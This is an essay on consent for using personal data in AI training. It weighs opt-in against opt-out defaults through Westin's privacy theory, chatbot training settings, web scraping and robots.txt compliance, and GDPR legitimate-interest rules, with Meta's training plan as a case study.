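Although he is known for defining privacy as control, Westin neither endorsed nor rejected "all-opt-in" proposals in his advice to Congress, noting that it had only begun to debate their costs. He reported that the great majority of consumers favoured "notice and choice", meaning that a company tells people what it does with their data and lets them choose. With proper notice and choice, more than three in four found it acceptable for businesses to compile profiles of their interests and send them offers. He also reported that large majorities wanted legal rules for financial and health information. Westin, some of whose own surveys were sponsored by businesses, warned members that surveys are a poor guide to the details of legislation and that they should check who had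 paid for a survey and how its questions were phrased.

Another witness, Humphrey Taylor of the Harris Poll, reported that 94 per cent of online consumers thought it essential or very important that websites ask permission before using their information for a new purpose. Taken literally, this is overwhelming support for opt-in, and training on chats that people began for other reasons looks like a new purpose. But the question did not mention any downside or cover what a website should do about people who never answer. Someone could support both "ask permission" and a clear notice with an opt-out.

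In the example of the million users, if all of Westin's pragmatists agreed to training, 75 per cent of users would be willing, and opt-out would be the better default even for someone who counts including an unwilling user as three times as bad as leaving out a willing one. If only half of the pragmatists agreed, the share would fall to about 44 per cent, and opt-in would make fewer mistakes even with no extra weight. The better default therefore depends on whether the pragmatists trust AI companies.

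Cate and Staten concluded that the vast majority of American adults did not object, because fewer than 3 per cent had used the Direct Marketing Association's opt-out over the previous decade. Westin's survey makes this hard to believe. If a quarter of adults were fundamentalists, the group most hostile to such uses of their data, then at least 88 per cent of fundamentalists did not opt out, even if only fundamentalists used the scheme. Many of them had probably never heard of it.

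Public Citizen's *Hoofnagle & Urban Reexamine Alan Westin's Privacy Classifications of Consumers* reproduces the summary of a 2014 article that disputes Westin's category of the pragmatist. Chris Hoofnagle and Jennifer Urban, of the University of California, Berkeley, surveyed American internet and mobile phone users by telephone over four years. They found that many people did not know what businesses did with their data or how far the law protected them. When interviewers explained what a service offered and what data it took in return, the pragmatists did not behave as Westin's model predicted. Hoofnagle and Urban conclude that Westin's division of consumers "lacks validity in important dimensions" and that the typical pragmatist makes choices with large gaps in knowledge.

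Signs of this appeared at the 2001 hearing itself. Lee Rainie of the Pew Internet & American Life Project reported that 56 per cent of internet users did not know what a cookie was, although websites used cookies to track them. People cannot weigh a risk against a benefit if they have not heard of the risk. Opt-out suffers most from this, because it counts the silence of uninformed people as agreement. Opt-in suffers too, because a user who clicks yes without understanding the question has not determined very much.

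### Consent under pressure

People can know what they are agreeing to and still not choose freely. Arthur Miller, the law professor who had criticised Westin's property proposal, headed a part of his 1969 article "The Consent Placebo". He distrusted consent that people give under pressure. Like a placebo, a signature on a form can make people feel protected without protecting their privacy.

AI companies can put pressure on people by taking away a feature if they refuse training. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, interviewed 19 ChatGPT users and showed them how to refuse training as the service worked in August 2023. Fourteen had not heard that they could refuse. Eighteen of the 19 found the switch in the settings, but it also turned off the chat history. Several hesitated or decided against it because they wanted to keep their old conversations. OpenAI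 offered a separate form that left the history alone, but the link was inside a help article, and none of the participants found it on their own.

OpenAI separated the two settings in April 2024, but the interviews still show why a nominal opt-out may be weak evidence of what users want. Most participants liked the option once they knew about it, and many wanted to use it even though what they had shared did not worry them. Many were also happy to contribute data to improve the system. With only 19 participants, the study is too small to show how common these attitudes are.

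The wording of a setting can also pressure users. King and colleagues criticise OpenAI for labelling its training switch "Improve the model for everyone", because a user who turns it off appears to be letting other people down. Companies usually give their business customers an opt-in rule, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that opt-in is unworkable. They accept it where the customer has lawyers and can take a large contract elsewhere.

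### What the settings in chatbots do

Anthropic's switch from opt-in to opt-out in 2025 is the clearest test of these arguments, because the same company used both systems. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, describe the opt-in rule as the most restrictive, on paper, of the companies they examined. The opt-out rule covered the Free, Pro and Max plans, including coding sessions, but not business customers.

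The pop-up met the demand for knowledge better than a switch buried in a menu would have, because existing users had to answer it. It also tied training to the longer retention period, so a user who would gladly help improve Claude but doesn't want a company to keep her conversations for five years can't agree to one without the other.

On other services, users had to look for the setting. In September 2025, according to Mireshghallah and Li, ChatGPT users could refuse training in their settings, on a separate privacy website or by using a temporary chat. Gemini users had to find the control on Google's general activity page, among those for dozens of other services. On X, the control for its chatbot Grok was under privacy and safety, then data sharing and personalisation, then Grok. King and colleagues could not find a clear way to refuse in Meta's policies of May 2025, although Europeans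 had a legal right to object.

The most recent audit, *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026), is broader. The researchers started with the ten largest technology companies, the ten most valuable AI companies and two developers of popular chatbots. Four of these 22 companies had no suitable product, so the audit covers 30 products from the other 18. In October 2026 the researchers used a language model to find the companies' policies and help pages, had people check them, and counted the controls that the documents describe.

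| What the user can do | Products that document it |
|---|---|
| Delete data | 27 of 30 |
| Refuse model training | 18 of 29 |
| Set how long the company keeps data | 16 of 30 |
| Refuse sale or sharing for advertising | 14 of 29 |
| Refuse use for analytics or product improvement | 7 of 29 |
| Refuse human review | 6 of 30 |

The totals differ because some controls do not apply to every product. Some of the 11 products without a training opt-out may never train on users' data, and so would not need the setting. Kochar and colleagues read the documents from the United States, so the count may miss settings that exist only in Europe. They did not test whether the controls work.

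Keeping a default can show what people want only if they know what the default is. Companies stated the default for 40 per cent of the settings and actions in the audit, and for 19 per cent of the opt-outs that people have to request from the company. So for many products, a company can infer almost nothing from users' silence, because users could not have found out what they were accepting.

### What a refusal leaves out

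Suppose Ana finds the setting and switches training off, then clicks the thumbs-down button when the assistant gives her a wrong answer about her medication. Under the 2025 terms that Mireshghallah and Li quote, OpenAI may then train on the entire conversation despite her opt-out. Anthropic kept conversations with feedback for up to ten years. Google kept them for up to three years, separated from the user's account and not covered by her deletion requests. Kochar and colleagues report that by October 2026, a Gemini user who had turned off the Keep Activity setting and then sent feedback also gave Google the last 24 hours of her chats.

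Ana clicked the button to complain about an answer. Companies can say that her click was an act, unlike leaving a default alone, but for it to count as consent to training, she would at least have to know that the company treats it that way. The company could tell her in a line next to the button.

Safety review is a better candidate for an exception. Mireshghallah and Li report that Anthropic kept chats for up to two years if its automated filters had flagged them, and kept the filters' scores for up to seven. OpenAI kept flagged material for at least 30 days and could extend that indefinitely. Screening chats for requests for help with weapons seems to fall under Westin's exception for properly identified antisocial activity, though Mireshghallah and Li object that users cannot see the criteria for flagging a chat.

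Human review is the exception that matters most for Westin's definition. A person who reads Ana's chats learns about her illness, so even the narrow reading of "communicated to others" covers review. Google warns Gemini users not to enter anything they would not want a reviewer to see. Contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta told reporters that they routinely saw identifying information, and the reporters, whose work King and colleagues cite, identified at least one user from the chats. Yet only 6 of the 30 products in the 2026 audit let users refuse human review, a third as many as let them refuse training, which may reveal nothing to anyone.

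Most companies also keep chats for some time after a user refuses to let them be used for training. Temporary or incognito modes, which keep a single conversation out of training, do not delete it immediately. In the 2026 audit, Claude kept such chats for 30 days, Gemini for 72 hours and Perplexity, an AI search service, for 24 hours. Lawsuits can lengthen these periods. In May 2025, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve consumers' ChatGPT conversations, including deleted ones, because of a lawsuit by the *New York Times* that had nothing to do with those consumers.

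The training setting applies only going forward. Mireshghallah and Li found that Anthropic gave users no control over conversations they had already shared through feedback. Kochar and colleagues describe a smaller gap that a company could close easily. A training system may prepare a batch of chats for export before a user refuses and run the export afterwards. Unless the system checks the user's current setting when it admits the data, a timely refusal has no effect. Giving effect to a refusal is much harder once a model has learned from the data.

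A single setting works less well for AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. If Ana asks an agent to book a trip, it may read her calendar and pass her name and dates to a travel company's agent, which passes them to a hotel's. She has a setting with the company that provides her agent, but she may never have heard of the others. Only 18 of the 30 products in the audit let users control which connected services and third parties receive their data.

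Kochar and colleagues propose that agents use data only for the task at hand and that training require the user's explicit permission. They built prototypes to show that this is possible. In one, a patient asks what her blood pressure reading means, and the system can also send the conversation to an analytics log, a training dataset and a drug advertiser. She can block each of these separately and still get the same answer. In another, a user lets a productivity assistant search the web and open her files. Six months later, the company adds a tool that sends emails and one that tracks her behaviour. Without a check, both tools run as though her original consent covered them. The prototype keeps them off until she approves them.

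## Scraped pages and data about other people

A chatbot company can show its users a training setting, but a company that copies the forum where Ana wrote about her illness has no account for her and cannot show her anything. Westin's definition most strongly supports asking first when a company she has never dealt with takes a copy of her message, which is also when asking is hardest.

### Nobody to ask

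A crawler, the program that does the copying, receives the text of Ana's message, the date and her chosen username, but not an email address. To ask for her permission, the developer would first have to find out who she is, perhaps by searching for the same username on other sites. It would then hold her name alongside her illness. Asking her would therefore require the developer to end what Westin called anonymity, which she had on the forum.

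The number of people adds to the difficulty. According to *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), C4, a public text collection that developers use for training, draws on 15.9 million web domains. If a developer had to find just one person per domain, at the roughly $30 that the telephone company US West spent on each customer, the search would cost about $480 million. The largest AI companies could pay that, but many sites mention hundreds of people, and spending more would not guarantee finding an address for each of them.

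The legal scholars Solove and Hartzog (2025) write in *The Great Scrape* that getting consent from every scraped person is "practically impossible". They say scrapers give people no notice before, during or after the copying. A scraper could post a general notice on its own website, but most people do not know which companies have copied pages about them, so they would not know where to look.

Without notice, the default would decide for nearly everyone whose data appears on scraped pages, compared with 800,000 of the million chatbot users in the example. Opt-in would exclude the data of everyone the developer cannot reach, which comes close to a ban on scraping personal data, while opt-out would include it all.

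Opponents of opt-in can say that a rule nobody can follow is a bad rule. Solove and Hartzog think scraping conflicts with nearly every principle of privacy law, but they reject a general ban because search engines, archives, journalists and researchers also scrape. A supporter of opt-in can reply that the rule could cover only AI training. Developers would still have licensed text and the chats of users who agreed. This reply seems right to me as far as Ana's claim goes, because the difficulty of finding her is no evidence that she agrees. But the burden would be heavy, and Westin allowed society to weigh such a burden against her wish.

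### Whether publishing settles the matter

Developers usually answer that the information was already public. OpenAI defends its scraping this way, and so does Clearview AI, which copied more than three billion images to build a facial recognition system. In Westin's terms, the argument is that when Ana wrote on a page anyone could open, she decided "to what extent" her information would be shared.

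The argument has some force. Ana could have chosen a forum that required a password. If publishing had no bearing on consent, people would need permission to quote a public speech. On the narrow reading of Westin, information is communicated only when somebody learns something, and a model that repeats her message gives people information they could have read themselves.

Solove and Hartzog distinguish three meanings of "public." Information can be public because many people know it or can easily find it, or because an authority has officially opened it, as with a court record. People may also call information public simply to mean that it is not private, which assumes the answer to whether it is private. Anyone could open Ana's message, but perhaps only forty patients did, and no authority ever declared it open for general use.

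People also rely on information being hard to find. Solove and Hartzog give the example of someone who takes out the rubbish in pyjamas because hardly anybody will probably be passing. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly when reporters asked for the FBI's compilations of people's criminal records. The individual records were open to the public, but the Court saw a "vast difference" between papers scattered across courthouses and police stations and a computerised summary in one place. In *Bad Bots*, a student note in a Harvard law journal, Xiao likewise argues that people keep privacy interests in what they post because they post in conditions of obscurity and trust.

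Westin's definition also covers when information is communicated. Solove and Hartzog see the popularity of delete and edit buttons as a sign that people intend even their public posts to be temporary. They also cite studies in which people who wanted to share things on social media were reluctant to let others download them. Westin's stranger soon moves on, but a scraped copy can stay in a dataset after Ana has deleted the original.

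Westin's states of privacy do little to settle the question. Anonymity protects Ana as long as nobody connects the message with her, and reserve depends on the discretion of people who know her. A crawler's operator doesn't owe her a friend's discretion, and it may keep a copy of the message where a stranger would move on. Westin says little about what people may do with information they obtained openly.

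The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum addresses this in her theory of contextual integrity, set out in *Privacy in Context* (2010). She judges a flow of information by the norms of the setting it came from. She describes each flow by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the condition on which it passes, such as confidentiality or payment. *How To Think About End-to-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the theory with a child whom a psychiatrist diagnoses with ADHD. If the psychiatrist is in private practice, telling the child's teacher would be a serious violation. If the school employs the psychiatrist, the family may expect the teacher to know.

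On the forum, Ana told other patients about her own health on the understanding that they would help one another. When a developer copies her message, it goes to a company, and that understanding no longer holds. The copying therefore breaks the forum's norms, even though no one hacked the site. If Ana also has a public professional profile, which she wrote so that strangers would evaluate her, a recruiter's program that reads it is much closer to the use she intended. Both pages are equally open, so the fact that they are public cannot explain the difference.

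Contextual integrity does not by itself justify an opt-in rule, because consent is only one of the conditions under which information can properly be shared. A doctor may send notes to a specialist without asking the patient each time. Consent also does not excuse every breach, and Knodel and colleagues object that blanket consent ignores the norms of particular settings. Someone who wants an opt-in rule can use the theory to show that publishing information does not settle whether others may reuse it, but needs Westin's claim to show that Ana should decide.

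One objection to Nissenbaum is that norms change. If companies scrape everything for long enough, people may come to expect it, and the practice would then justify itself. She responds by starting from the established norms and asking whether a new practice serves the purposes of the setting better. Patients might gain from a model that explains their disease well, but they would lose if fear of scraping stopped them from writing frankly to one another. Judging which effect is larger requires evidence that the theory does not provide.

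Once Ana's message is published, strangers may therefore read it. It is much less clear that publication settles what they may do with their copies, especially if Westin's claim covers uses, as he wrote in 2003. Some researchers have responded by limiting what they do with public posts. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.7 million Reddit posts for reports of harm from AI. They acknowledged that public availability does not amount to implicit consent, but they did not ask the writers for consent. They used a collection that takes account of deleted posts, released summaries so that nobody could search for the originals, and chose a language model whose provider promised not to train on the material. The last two steps resemble the promises of confidentiality that led Westin to excuse opinion pollsters, but a developer that trains on posts cannot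 promise not to train on them.

### Records that concern several people

Suppose Ana uses a group chat to tell three friends about her treatment, and one of them wants to give the chat to an AI company. Knodel and colleagues point out that the law treats consent as an individual's permission, and that only a legal representative can consent for someone else. These rules fit a group chat badly, because the conversation concerns all four members and the information in it does not belong to any one of them.

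If everyone has to agree, the developer will lose most chats even when most people are willing. Suppose each of the four agrees independently with probability 0.8. The probability that all four agree is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. In a group of ten it is about 11 per cent. If one member's agreement is enough, the probability that at least one of the four agrees is 99.8 per cent.

Friends do not decide independently. All four agree 80 per cent of the time if they always think alike, but only 20 per cent of the time if no two ever refuse the same chat. Whether silence counts as consent makes a greater difference. If only 10 per cent of people ever switch training on, as in the example of the million users, four members choosing independently would all do so in one group out of 10,000.

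Unanimity lets one person block what three others want to contribute, and the rule of one lets a friend disclose Ana's illness without her consent. A developer could instead remove the messages of anyone who refuses, but replies such as "How did the biopsy go, Ana?" would remain, and they reveal a good deal on their own.

Knodel and colleagues examine messaging services with end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the intended recipients read a message. They conclude that a company cannot train a model for general use on these messages and still keep them private in this way. They also recommend that AI features in these services stay off until people opt in, that companies ask separately about using a feature and about training, and that they renew consent periodically. They list group consent among the matters that need care, but do not say how many members must agree. This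 question already mattered in practice when they wrote, because any member of a WhatsApp group could call up Meta's assistant by typing its name into the chat.

A friend can also paste the conversation into a chatbot. Knodel and colleagues treat this as one person's deliberate act, which may break a social norm, and distinguish it from a feature that a company builds and encourages people to use. In Westin's terms, the friend has not shown the discretion that reserve depends on. A company can respond by asking, before it trains on a pasted chat, whether the other people in it know.

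There is not always a clear limit to how many people a piece of data concerns. Genetic data reveals something about a person's whole family, including relatives she has never met. Knodel and colleagues cite Linnet Taylor and Luciano Floridi, who argue that when information is about a group, the consent of individual members is meaningless. Westin's definition can accommodate this argument because he gave the claim to groups as well as individuals. However, patients who share a disease have no procedure for deciding as a group, such as the vote a chat group of four could hold.

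### What others reveal about those who refuse

Even if Ana keeps every word about herself out of training, a developer can learn about people like her from those who agreed. Suppose 30 per cent of people have some trait and 10,000 randomly chosen people consent to reveal whether they have it. The usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 10,000), or about 0.9 percentage points, so roughly 95 out of 100 such samples will give an estimate between 29.1 and 30.9 per cent. The estimate will be at least this precise whether a thousand other people refused or a hundred million did.

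In the example of the million chatbot users, opt-in supplies 100,000 people's chats and opt-out supplies 900,000. If those people were typical, the developer's estimate of a common trait would have a margin of error of about 0.28 percentage points under opt-in and 0.09 under opt-out. The choice of default would therefore determine whether 800,000 people's chats enter the data, and would change the margin of error by about a fifth of a percentage point.

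Refusals matter more for rare conditions. If one person in 100,000 has a disease, the developer can expect one case under opt-in and nine under opt-out. Refusals can also bias the estimate when the people who refuse differ from those who take part. Patients with a stigmatised illness may refuse more often than others, and then the estimate will be too low however many people take part. Refusing gives those patients some protection, but it may also make the model less informative about their illness.

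Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum made the general argument in *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent* (2014). They called the problem the "tyranny of the minority", because the few who disclose something can expose the many who do not. In a well-known case, the American retailer Target used the purchases of women who had shared their due dates through its baby-shower registry to learn what pregnant women tend to buy. It could then look for the same purchases among other customers. A woman who had never told Target she was pregnant gained nothing by keeping quiet, because the store could infer it from her shopping. Barocas and Nissenbaum concluded that privacy rules rely on consent for more than it can do.

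The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen developed this into a theory of data in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021). She distinguishes the vertical relation between a person and the company that collects her data from the horizontal relations among people who share relevant features. Consent rules deal with the vertical relation, but much of the value of data comes from the horizontal ones, because a company collects information about one person to predict or influence others. If Ana's friend agrees to training, her choice affects patients she has never met, and nobody represents them in that decision. Viljoen's criticism therefore applies equally to opt-in and opt-out rules, and also to schemes that would pay people for their data.

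The main reply is that learning about a group does not disclose a person's data. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork helped devise differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change a result. She gives the example of a study that finds smoking causes cancer, after which a smoker's insurer may charge him more. The study has harmed him, but it would have reached the same finding without his record, so it did not reveal his data. If he could veto the finding, medical research would be impossible. Westin's tolerance of opinion polls suggests that he would have agreed with this reply.

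I find this reply convincing about training but incomplete about how the model is used afterward. Teaching a model how a disease usually begins discloses nothing about Ana. But if her employer gives the model her emails and asks whether she is likely to be ill, the employer learns something that is probably true of her and that she chose not to share. Westin objected to personality tests in hiring for much the same reason. His claim therefore covers the inference, but a consent rule for training data cannot prevent it, because the model could have learned the pattern from other people's data. To protect Ana, a rule would have to restrict what her employer may ask the model.

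### Website signals in place of personal consent

Developers cannot ask the people on a page for consent, so they look for instructions from the website, usually in its robots.txt file, a format that dates from the 1990s. The file names crawlers and lists the pages each should not visit. A site owner can refuse GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, and still admit OAI-SearchBot, which serves its search engine. A crawler's operator can ignore these rules, which the published standard describes as "not a form of access authorization", as Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*.

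Ana has no say in whether the forum admits crawlers. Solove and Hartzog observe that individuals do not control the robots.txt files or terms of service of the sites that hold their data. The forum's owner may refuse crawlers to save money on traffic, or admit them so that new patients can find the site, but neither decision is evidence of what Ana wants.

Longpre and colleagues examined about 14,000 domains behind C4 and two similar collections. They used archived copies to trace the sites' robots.txt files and terms of service from 2016 to April 2024. They counted text as restricted if its site completely barred at least one crawler from a group of AI developers and web archives. The restricted share of text in the three collections rose from about 1 per cent in mid-2023 to between 5 and 7 per cent by April 2024. Among the largest sources, it rose from under 3 per cent to between 20 and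 33 per cent. News sites, forums and social media accounted for most of the rise.

The audit also found many signs of confusion. Sites that refused one AI company often left out others, and 4.5 per cent barred crawler names that Anthropic does not recognise but not its real crawler, ClaudeBot. Terms of service restricted about 45 per cent of the text in C4, far more than robots.txt did, and many sites that forbade crawling in their terms had no robots.txt file at all. Longpre and colleagues decline to say whether sites that had no restrictions in earlier years were consenting. Given these mistakes, a missing restriction would be a poor guide even to what site owners wanted.

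Later measurements show that few ordinary sites refuse AI training, and that the owner seldom made the decision. Lawenda (2026), *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026. Between 0.7 and 3.8 per cent opted out of AI training. On the Czech list, default settings at web platforms and hosting companies produced 78 per cent of the opt-outs. The largest source was Shoptet, which runs online shops. Between August and September 2026 it began adding a line to its shops' files that permits search and refuses training, and about 60 per cent of its Czech shops now have it. Where owners have to turn on the refusal themselves, at most 2.1 per cent of a provider's sites refuse.

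Lawenda calls this "delegated consent", because a platform chooses on its customers' behalf. The platform decides for the site owner, who in turn decides for Ana. Lawenda's evidence also suggests that many studies undercount refusals. Researchers often take their lists of sites from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and sites that block its crawler rarely appear there. A random sample of all Slovak domains contained about 50% more opt-outs than the Slovak list from Common Crawl.

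Silence can mean something quite different on commercial sites. Mehri and colleagues read the files of 569 start-up companies and found that 82 per cent listed no AI crawler and 3 per cent blocked one that collects training data. These companies want strangers to find them, so their silence may well be agreement. The figures certainly do not apply to patients on a forum, and Mehri and colleagues, who sell measurements of how visible companies are in AI answers, caution against applying them to the web at large.

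Refusals also work only if crawlers obey them. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested this on one of their university's websites. They posted four versions of the site's robots.txt file for two weeks each, and the strictest barred most crawlers from every page. They measured what share of each crawler's requests went to the robots.txt file, which it could still read.

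| Crawler | Operator | Promised to obey | Requests that obeyed a total ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Yes | 100% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Yes | 100% |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | Yes | 100% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | No | 20% |
| Applebot | Apple | Yes | 4% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | No | 3% |

The results come from a single site, and some of the requests that broke the rules may have come from scrapers using a false name. Fifteen of the 47 crawlers never looked at the file during the total ban. Automated browsers that run without a screen, which scrapers often use without identifying themselves, obeyed about 1 per cent of the time. A site owner can therefore most easily refuse the companies that keep their promises.

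In August 2025 the network company Cloudflare documented that Perplexity was fetching pages under undeclared names from sites that had refused its declared crawler, according to *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a replacement protocol. *terms.txt* also reports that more than a third of the crawler requests Cloudflare classified came from multipurpose programs, so blocking training can also remove a site from search. The owner of a patients' forum might reasonably accept training to keep reaching patients.

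Even a refusal that every crawler obeys applies only to later visits. C4 comes from an April 2019 crawl, four years before the steep rise in restrictions on AI crawlers. If Ana's message was in that crawl, the forum's owner could block every crawler today and developers would still have the copy.

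## What privacy law requires before training

In 1983 West Germany's Constitutional Court turned a claim much like Westin's into a constitutional right. The government had planned a census for that spring that would require residents to answer questions about their homes, households and jobs, and would let local authorities compare the answers with their registers of residents. The court halted the census in April and gave its judgment on 15 December. It held that the constitution's protection of human dignity and personal freedom gives each person the right, in principle, to decide for herself when, and within what limits, to disclose facts about her life. Germans call this the right to informational self-determination.

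The judges held that no piece of data is trivial once computers can combine it with others. They also feared that people who cannot tell what others know about them will try not to attract attention, for example by staying away from a demonstration.

The court limited the right, much as Westin limited the desire for privacy. It held that no one has absolute control over her data, because information about a person also depicts social reality and so does not belong to her alone. This counts against Westin's proposal to treat personal information as property. The legislature may restrict the right if a statute serves an overriding public interest, states its purpose clearly and goes no further than necessary. The court therefore let most of the census stand but struck down the comparison with the registers, and the government held a revised census in 1987.

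The court was more lenient towards statistics than towards administration. Because nobody can list every purpose of a census in advance, it did not require a narrow purpose, but in return it required early anonymisation and strict secrecy. An AI developer could ask for similar latitude, since it cannot list every use of a general model either, but it would then have to provide similar safeguards.

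In the census case, the state could compel people to answer. Companies have freedoms of their own, so European legislators had to decide how far the right should limit them. Article 8 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows the use of personal data with the person's consent or on "some other legitimate basis laid down by law". Most AI training in Europe relies on a basis other than consent.

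### Why developers avoid consent

Under the GDPR, a company needs one of six legal grounds to use personal data: consent, a contract with the person, a legal duty, someone's vital interests, a public task or a legitimate interest. Most of these have little to do with building a chatbot. A contract is a poor fit too, because a company can answer a patient's question about her treatment without training its next model on that question.

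Consent comes closest to Westin's claim. In European law it is always opt-in, because the person must give it by a clear act, and silence or a pre-ticked box does not count. It must also be free, specific and informed, and the person can withdraw it at any time, as easily as she gave it.

Each of these conditions is a problem for a developer. A consent rule leaves out everyone who does nothing, and nobody can ask all the people whose information appears on scraped pages. If a person withdraws consent after training, the developer loses its legal basis for using data that has already shaped the weights. Under legitimate interest, the developer weighs the interests itself, records its reasoning and begins training, and it can include the data of people who have done nothing.

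Lawyers had come to consider it fairly safe to assume that legitimate interest could serve as the legal ground for AI training, and IAPP's *A view from Brussels* raises the possibility that it is the only one available.

### Three tests for legitimate interest

In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, issued Opinion 28/2024 in response to questions from the Irish regulator. According to McCann FitzGerald's *All I want for Christmas is…an EDPB opinion*, the Board accepted that legitimate interest can be the legal ground for every stage of an AI model's life, from development to use, but only if the company passes three tests.

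The company must first have a legitimate interest that is lawful, clearly described and not speculative. Building an assistant that talks with users qualifies, as does improving cybersecurity, and almost any other lawful AI product would too.

The use of personal data must also be necessary for that interest, so it fails this test if the company could reach its goal with less personal data or none. The test is hard to apply to single messages. Leaving out Ana's forum message would make no noticeable difference to a model trained on trillions of tokens. The same is true of every other message, but a developer that left them all out would have no model. The test can therefore hardly protect Ana as an individual. It works better on categories of data, because a developer can explain why it needs ordinary conversation but would struggle to explain why it needs surnames or diagnoses.

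Finally, the person's interests and rights must not override the company's interest. Much depends on what she could reasonably expect. Global Relay's *EDPB opinion on AI models and use of personal data* lists some of the Board's criteria, such as whether the data was public, how the person and the company are related, and the nature of the service. Ana has an account with the company that runs her assistant, and she has probably heard that such companies train on chats. She has no relationship with a developer that copies the patients' forum, and hardly anyone who wrote there twelve years ago expected such copying. A company can improve its chances of passing this test by reducing the intrusion. The Board suggests, among other measures, removing identifying details, waiting between collecting the data and training on it, and offering an opt-out from the start that requires no reasons.

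The opinion did not decide whether any particular model passes. It left leeway to national authorities (Armangau, 2024, *EU data watchdog sets terms for AI model's legitimate use*).

These tests fit Westin's whole definition better than his first sentence, because they weigh a person's wish against other interests. But Westin described a balance that depends on a society's political system, whereas under legitimate interest the company that wants the data makes the first assessment, and a regulator or court may review it later or never. Defenders can answer that the company must keep a written record and that regulators can stop the use. These safeguards give some protection against a company that regulators watch closely, such as Meta, but much less against a small developer that nobody has complained about.

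### How an objection works

Under Article 21 of the GDPR, a person can object to a use of her data that rests on legitimate interest by giving grounds that relate to her particular situation. Ana, for example, could write that her posts describe an illness. The company must then stop unless it shows compelling grounds that override her interests, or needs the data for a legal claim. This is a higher standard than before her objection, when the company had to conclude only that her interests did not outweigh its own.

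This is an opt-out that a company can sometimes refuse. A person who just dislikes AI may have no grounds relating to her particular situation, although on Westin's account she would be exercising her claim as much as Ana does. The GDPR already has a stronger version for direct marketing, where people need no reason and the company must always stop. Legislators could extend that version to AI training without requiring consent.

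People also need to know how their data is being used before they can object. A company must explicitly tell people about their right to object, at the latest when it first communicates with them. This works for users of a chatbot or a social network, but a developer that scrapes a forum may never communicate with the people who wrote there.

### Scraping under the 2026 draft guidelines

The EDPB published its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* in July 2026 and invited comments until 30 October. They cover private organisations that scrape pages for training, hire someone to do so or reuse a dataset that others have scraped. They don't cover companies' use of data they already hold, such as their own users' chats.

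Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* describes consent as "effectively off the table" because the Board considers it generally unworkable for large-scale scraping. Developers should instead rely on legitimate interest and pass its three tests. The Board has thus accepted the practical objection to opt-in, that a crawler's operator cannot ask millions of strangers for permission, and tries to protect those people in other ways.

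Normally a company that obtains someone's data from another source must tell her within a month. The GDPR makes an exception where this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. According to Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web*, a developer has to justify the exception for each dataset, taking into account how old the data is and how many people it concerns. Both factors count against Ana, whose message is twelve years old and one of a great many. A developer that uses the exception must instead publish details, including information about its crawler and, as far as possible, a list of its sources. To find the forum on such a list, Ana would have to know which developer's list to check.

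The Board also wants developers to let people opt out before collection. A developer can honour an opt-out only if it can recognise the person's data, so the person has to provide a name or username. Meta has a form for Europeans without an account who want to object to its use of public web data. According to Datenschutz Hamburg, this form requires more details than the form for users, as well as supporting documents.

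The draft's advice on what to leave out may help Ana more. Developers should set precise criteria before collecting, filter out certain kinds of data, and skip websites that clearly oppose scraping or that structurally contain certain types of data. A forum where patients discuss their illnesses would be an obvious site to exclude. If developers followed the advice, her message would stay out of new datasets, as it would have under opt-in, without anyone asking her or her doing anything.

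The GDPR has stricter rules for health data. It prohibits using data about health, religion, political opinions and several other subjects unless an exception applies, and legitimate interest is not one. The main exceptions here are explicit consent, which makes this part of the GDPR an opt-in rule, and data that a person has "manifestly made public" herself. Ana's forum message may fall under the second exception, although it is debatable whether someone writing to fellow patients under a username has manifestly made her illness public. A friend's post about her illness does not, because Ana did not publish it.

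Nobody can scrape the web without picking up some health data, so a strict prohibition would end scraping. The Board found a possible solution in *GC and Others*, a 2019 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice about links in Google's search results. The court held that the prohibition binds a search engine only within its responsibilities, powers and capabilities. The Board considers that this reasoning can apply to developers that pick up sensitive data incidentally, if they take measures against collecting and spreading it. A developer that deliberately crawled a patients' forum would struggle to argue that it collected the health data incidentally.

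Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) praises the Board for being frank about practical difficulties but finds that its draft does not always adjust the requirements to them. This criticism has some merit on notice, because the Board excuses developers from notifying people individually but still relies on those people to exercise their rights.

### Meta and public posts

Meta's attempt to train on Europeans' public posts shows how the rules work under regulatory supervision. In March 2024 Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) that it planned to train its language model on public content that adults in Europe had shared on Facebook and Instagram. The DPC supervises Meta for the whole EU because the company's European headquarters are in Ireland. On 10 June Meta announced that training would begin on 26 June.

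By then the Austrian privacy organisation noyb had filed complaints arguing that Meta should ask users for their consent, and the consumer association in North Rhine-Westphalia had sent a formal warning. Meta paused the plan after the DPC also raised concerns. In September the DPC asked the EDPB for an opinion, which became Opinion 28/2024.

Meta returned with a revised plan, and on 14 April 2025 it announced a new start date of 27 May. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) lists what had changed:

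- Meta notified all users individually in both 2024 and 2025, and gave them longer notice.
- It made the objection form easier to use and available inside its apps across Europe.
- It offered the form for more than a year before training began.
- It added measures to remove identifying details from the data and to filter the model's output.

The DPC also required Meta to report in October 2025 on how well the safeguards worked. These improvements all concern notice, objection and safeguards. Meta's legal basis was still legitimate interest, and it trained on the posts of people who did not object.

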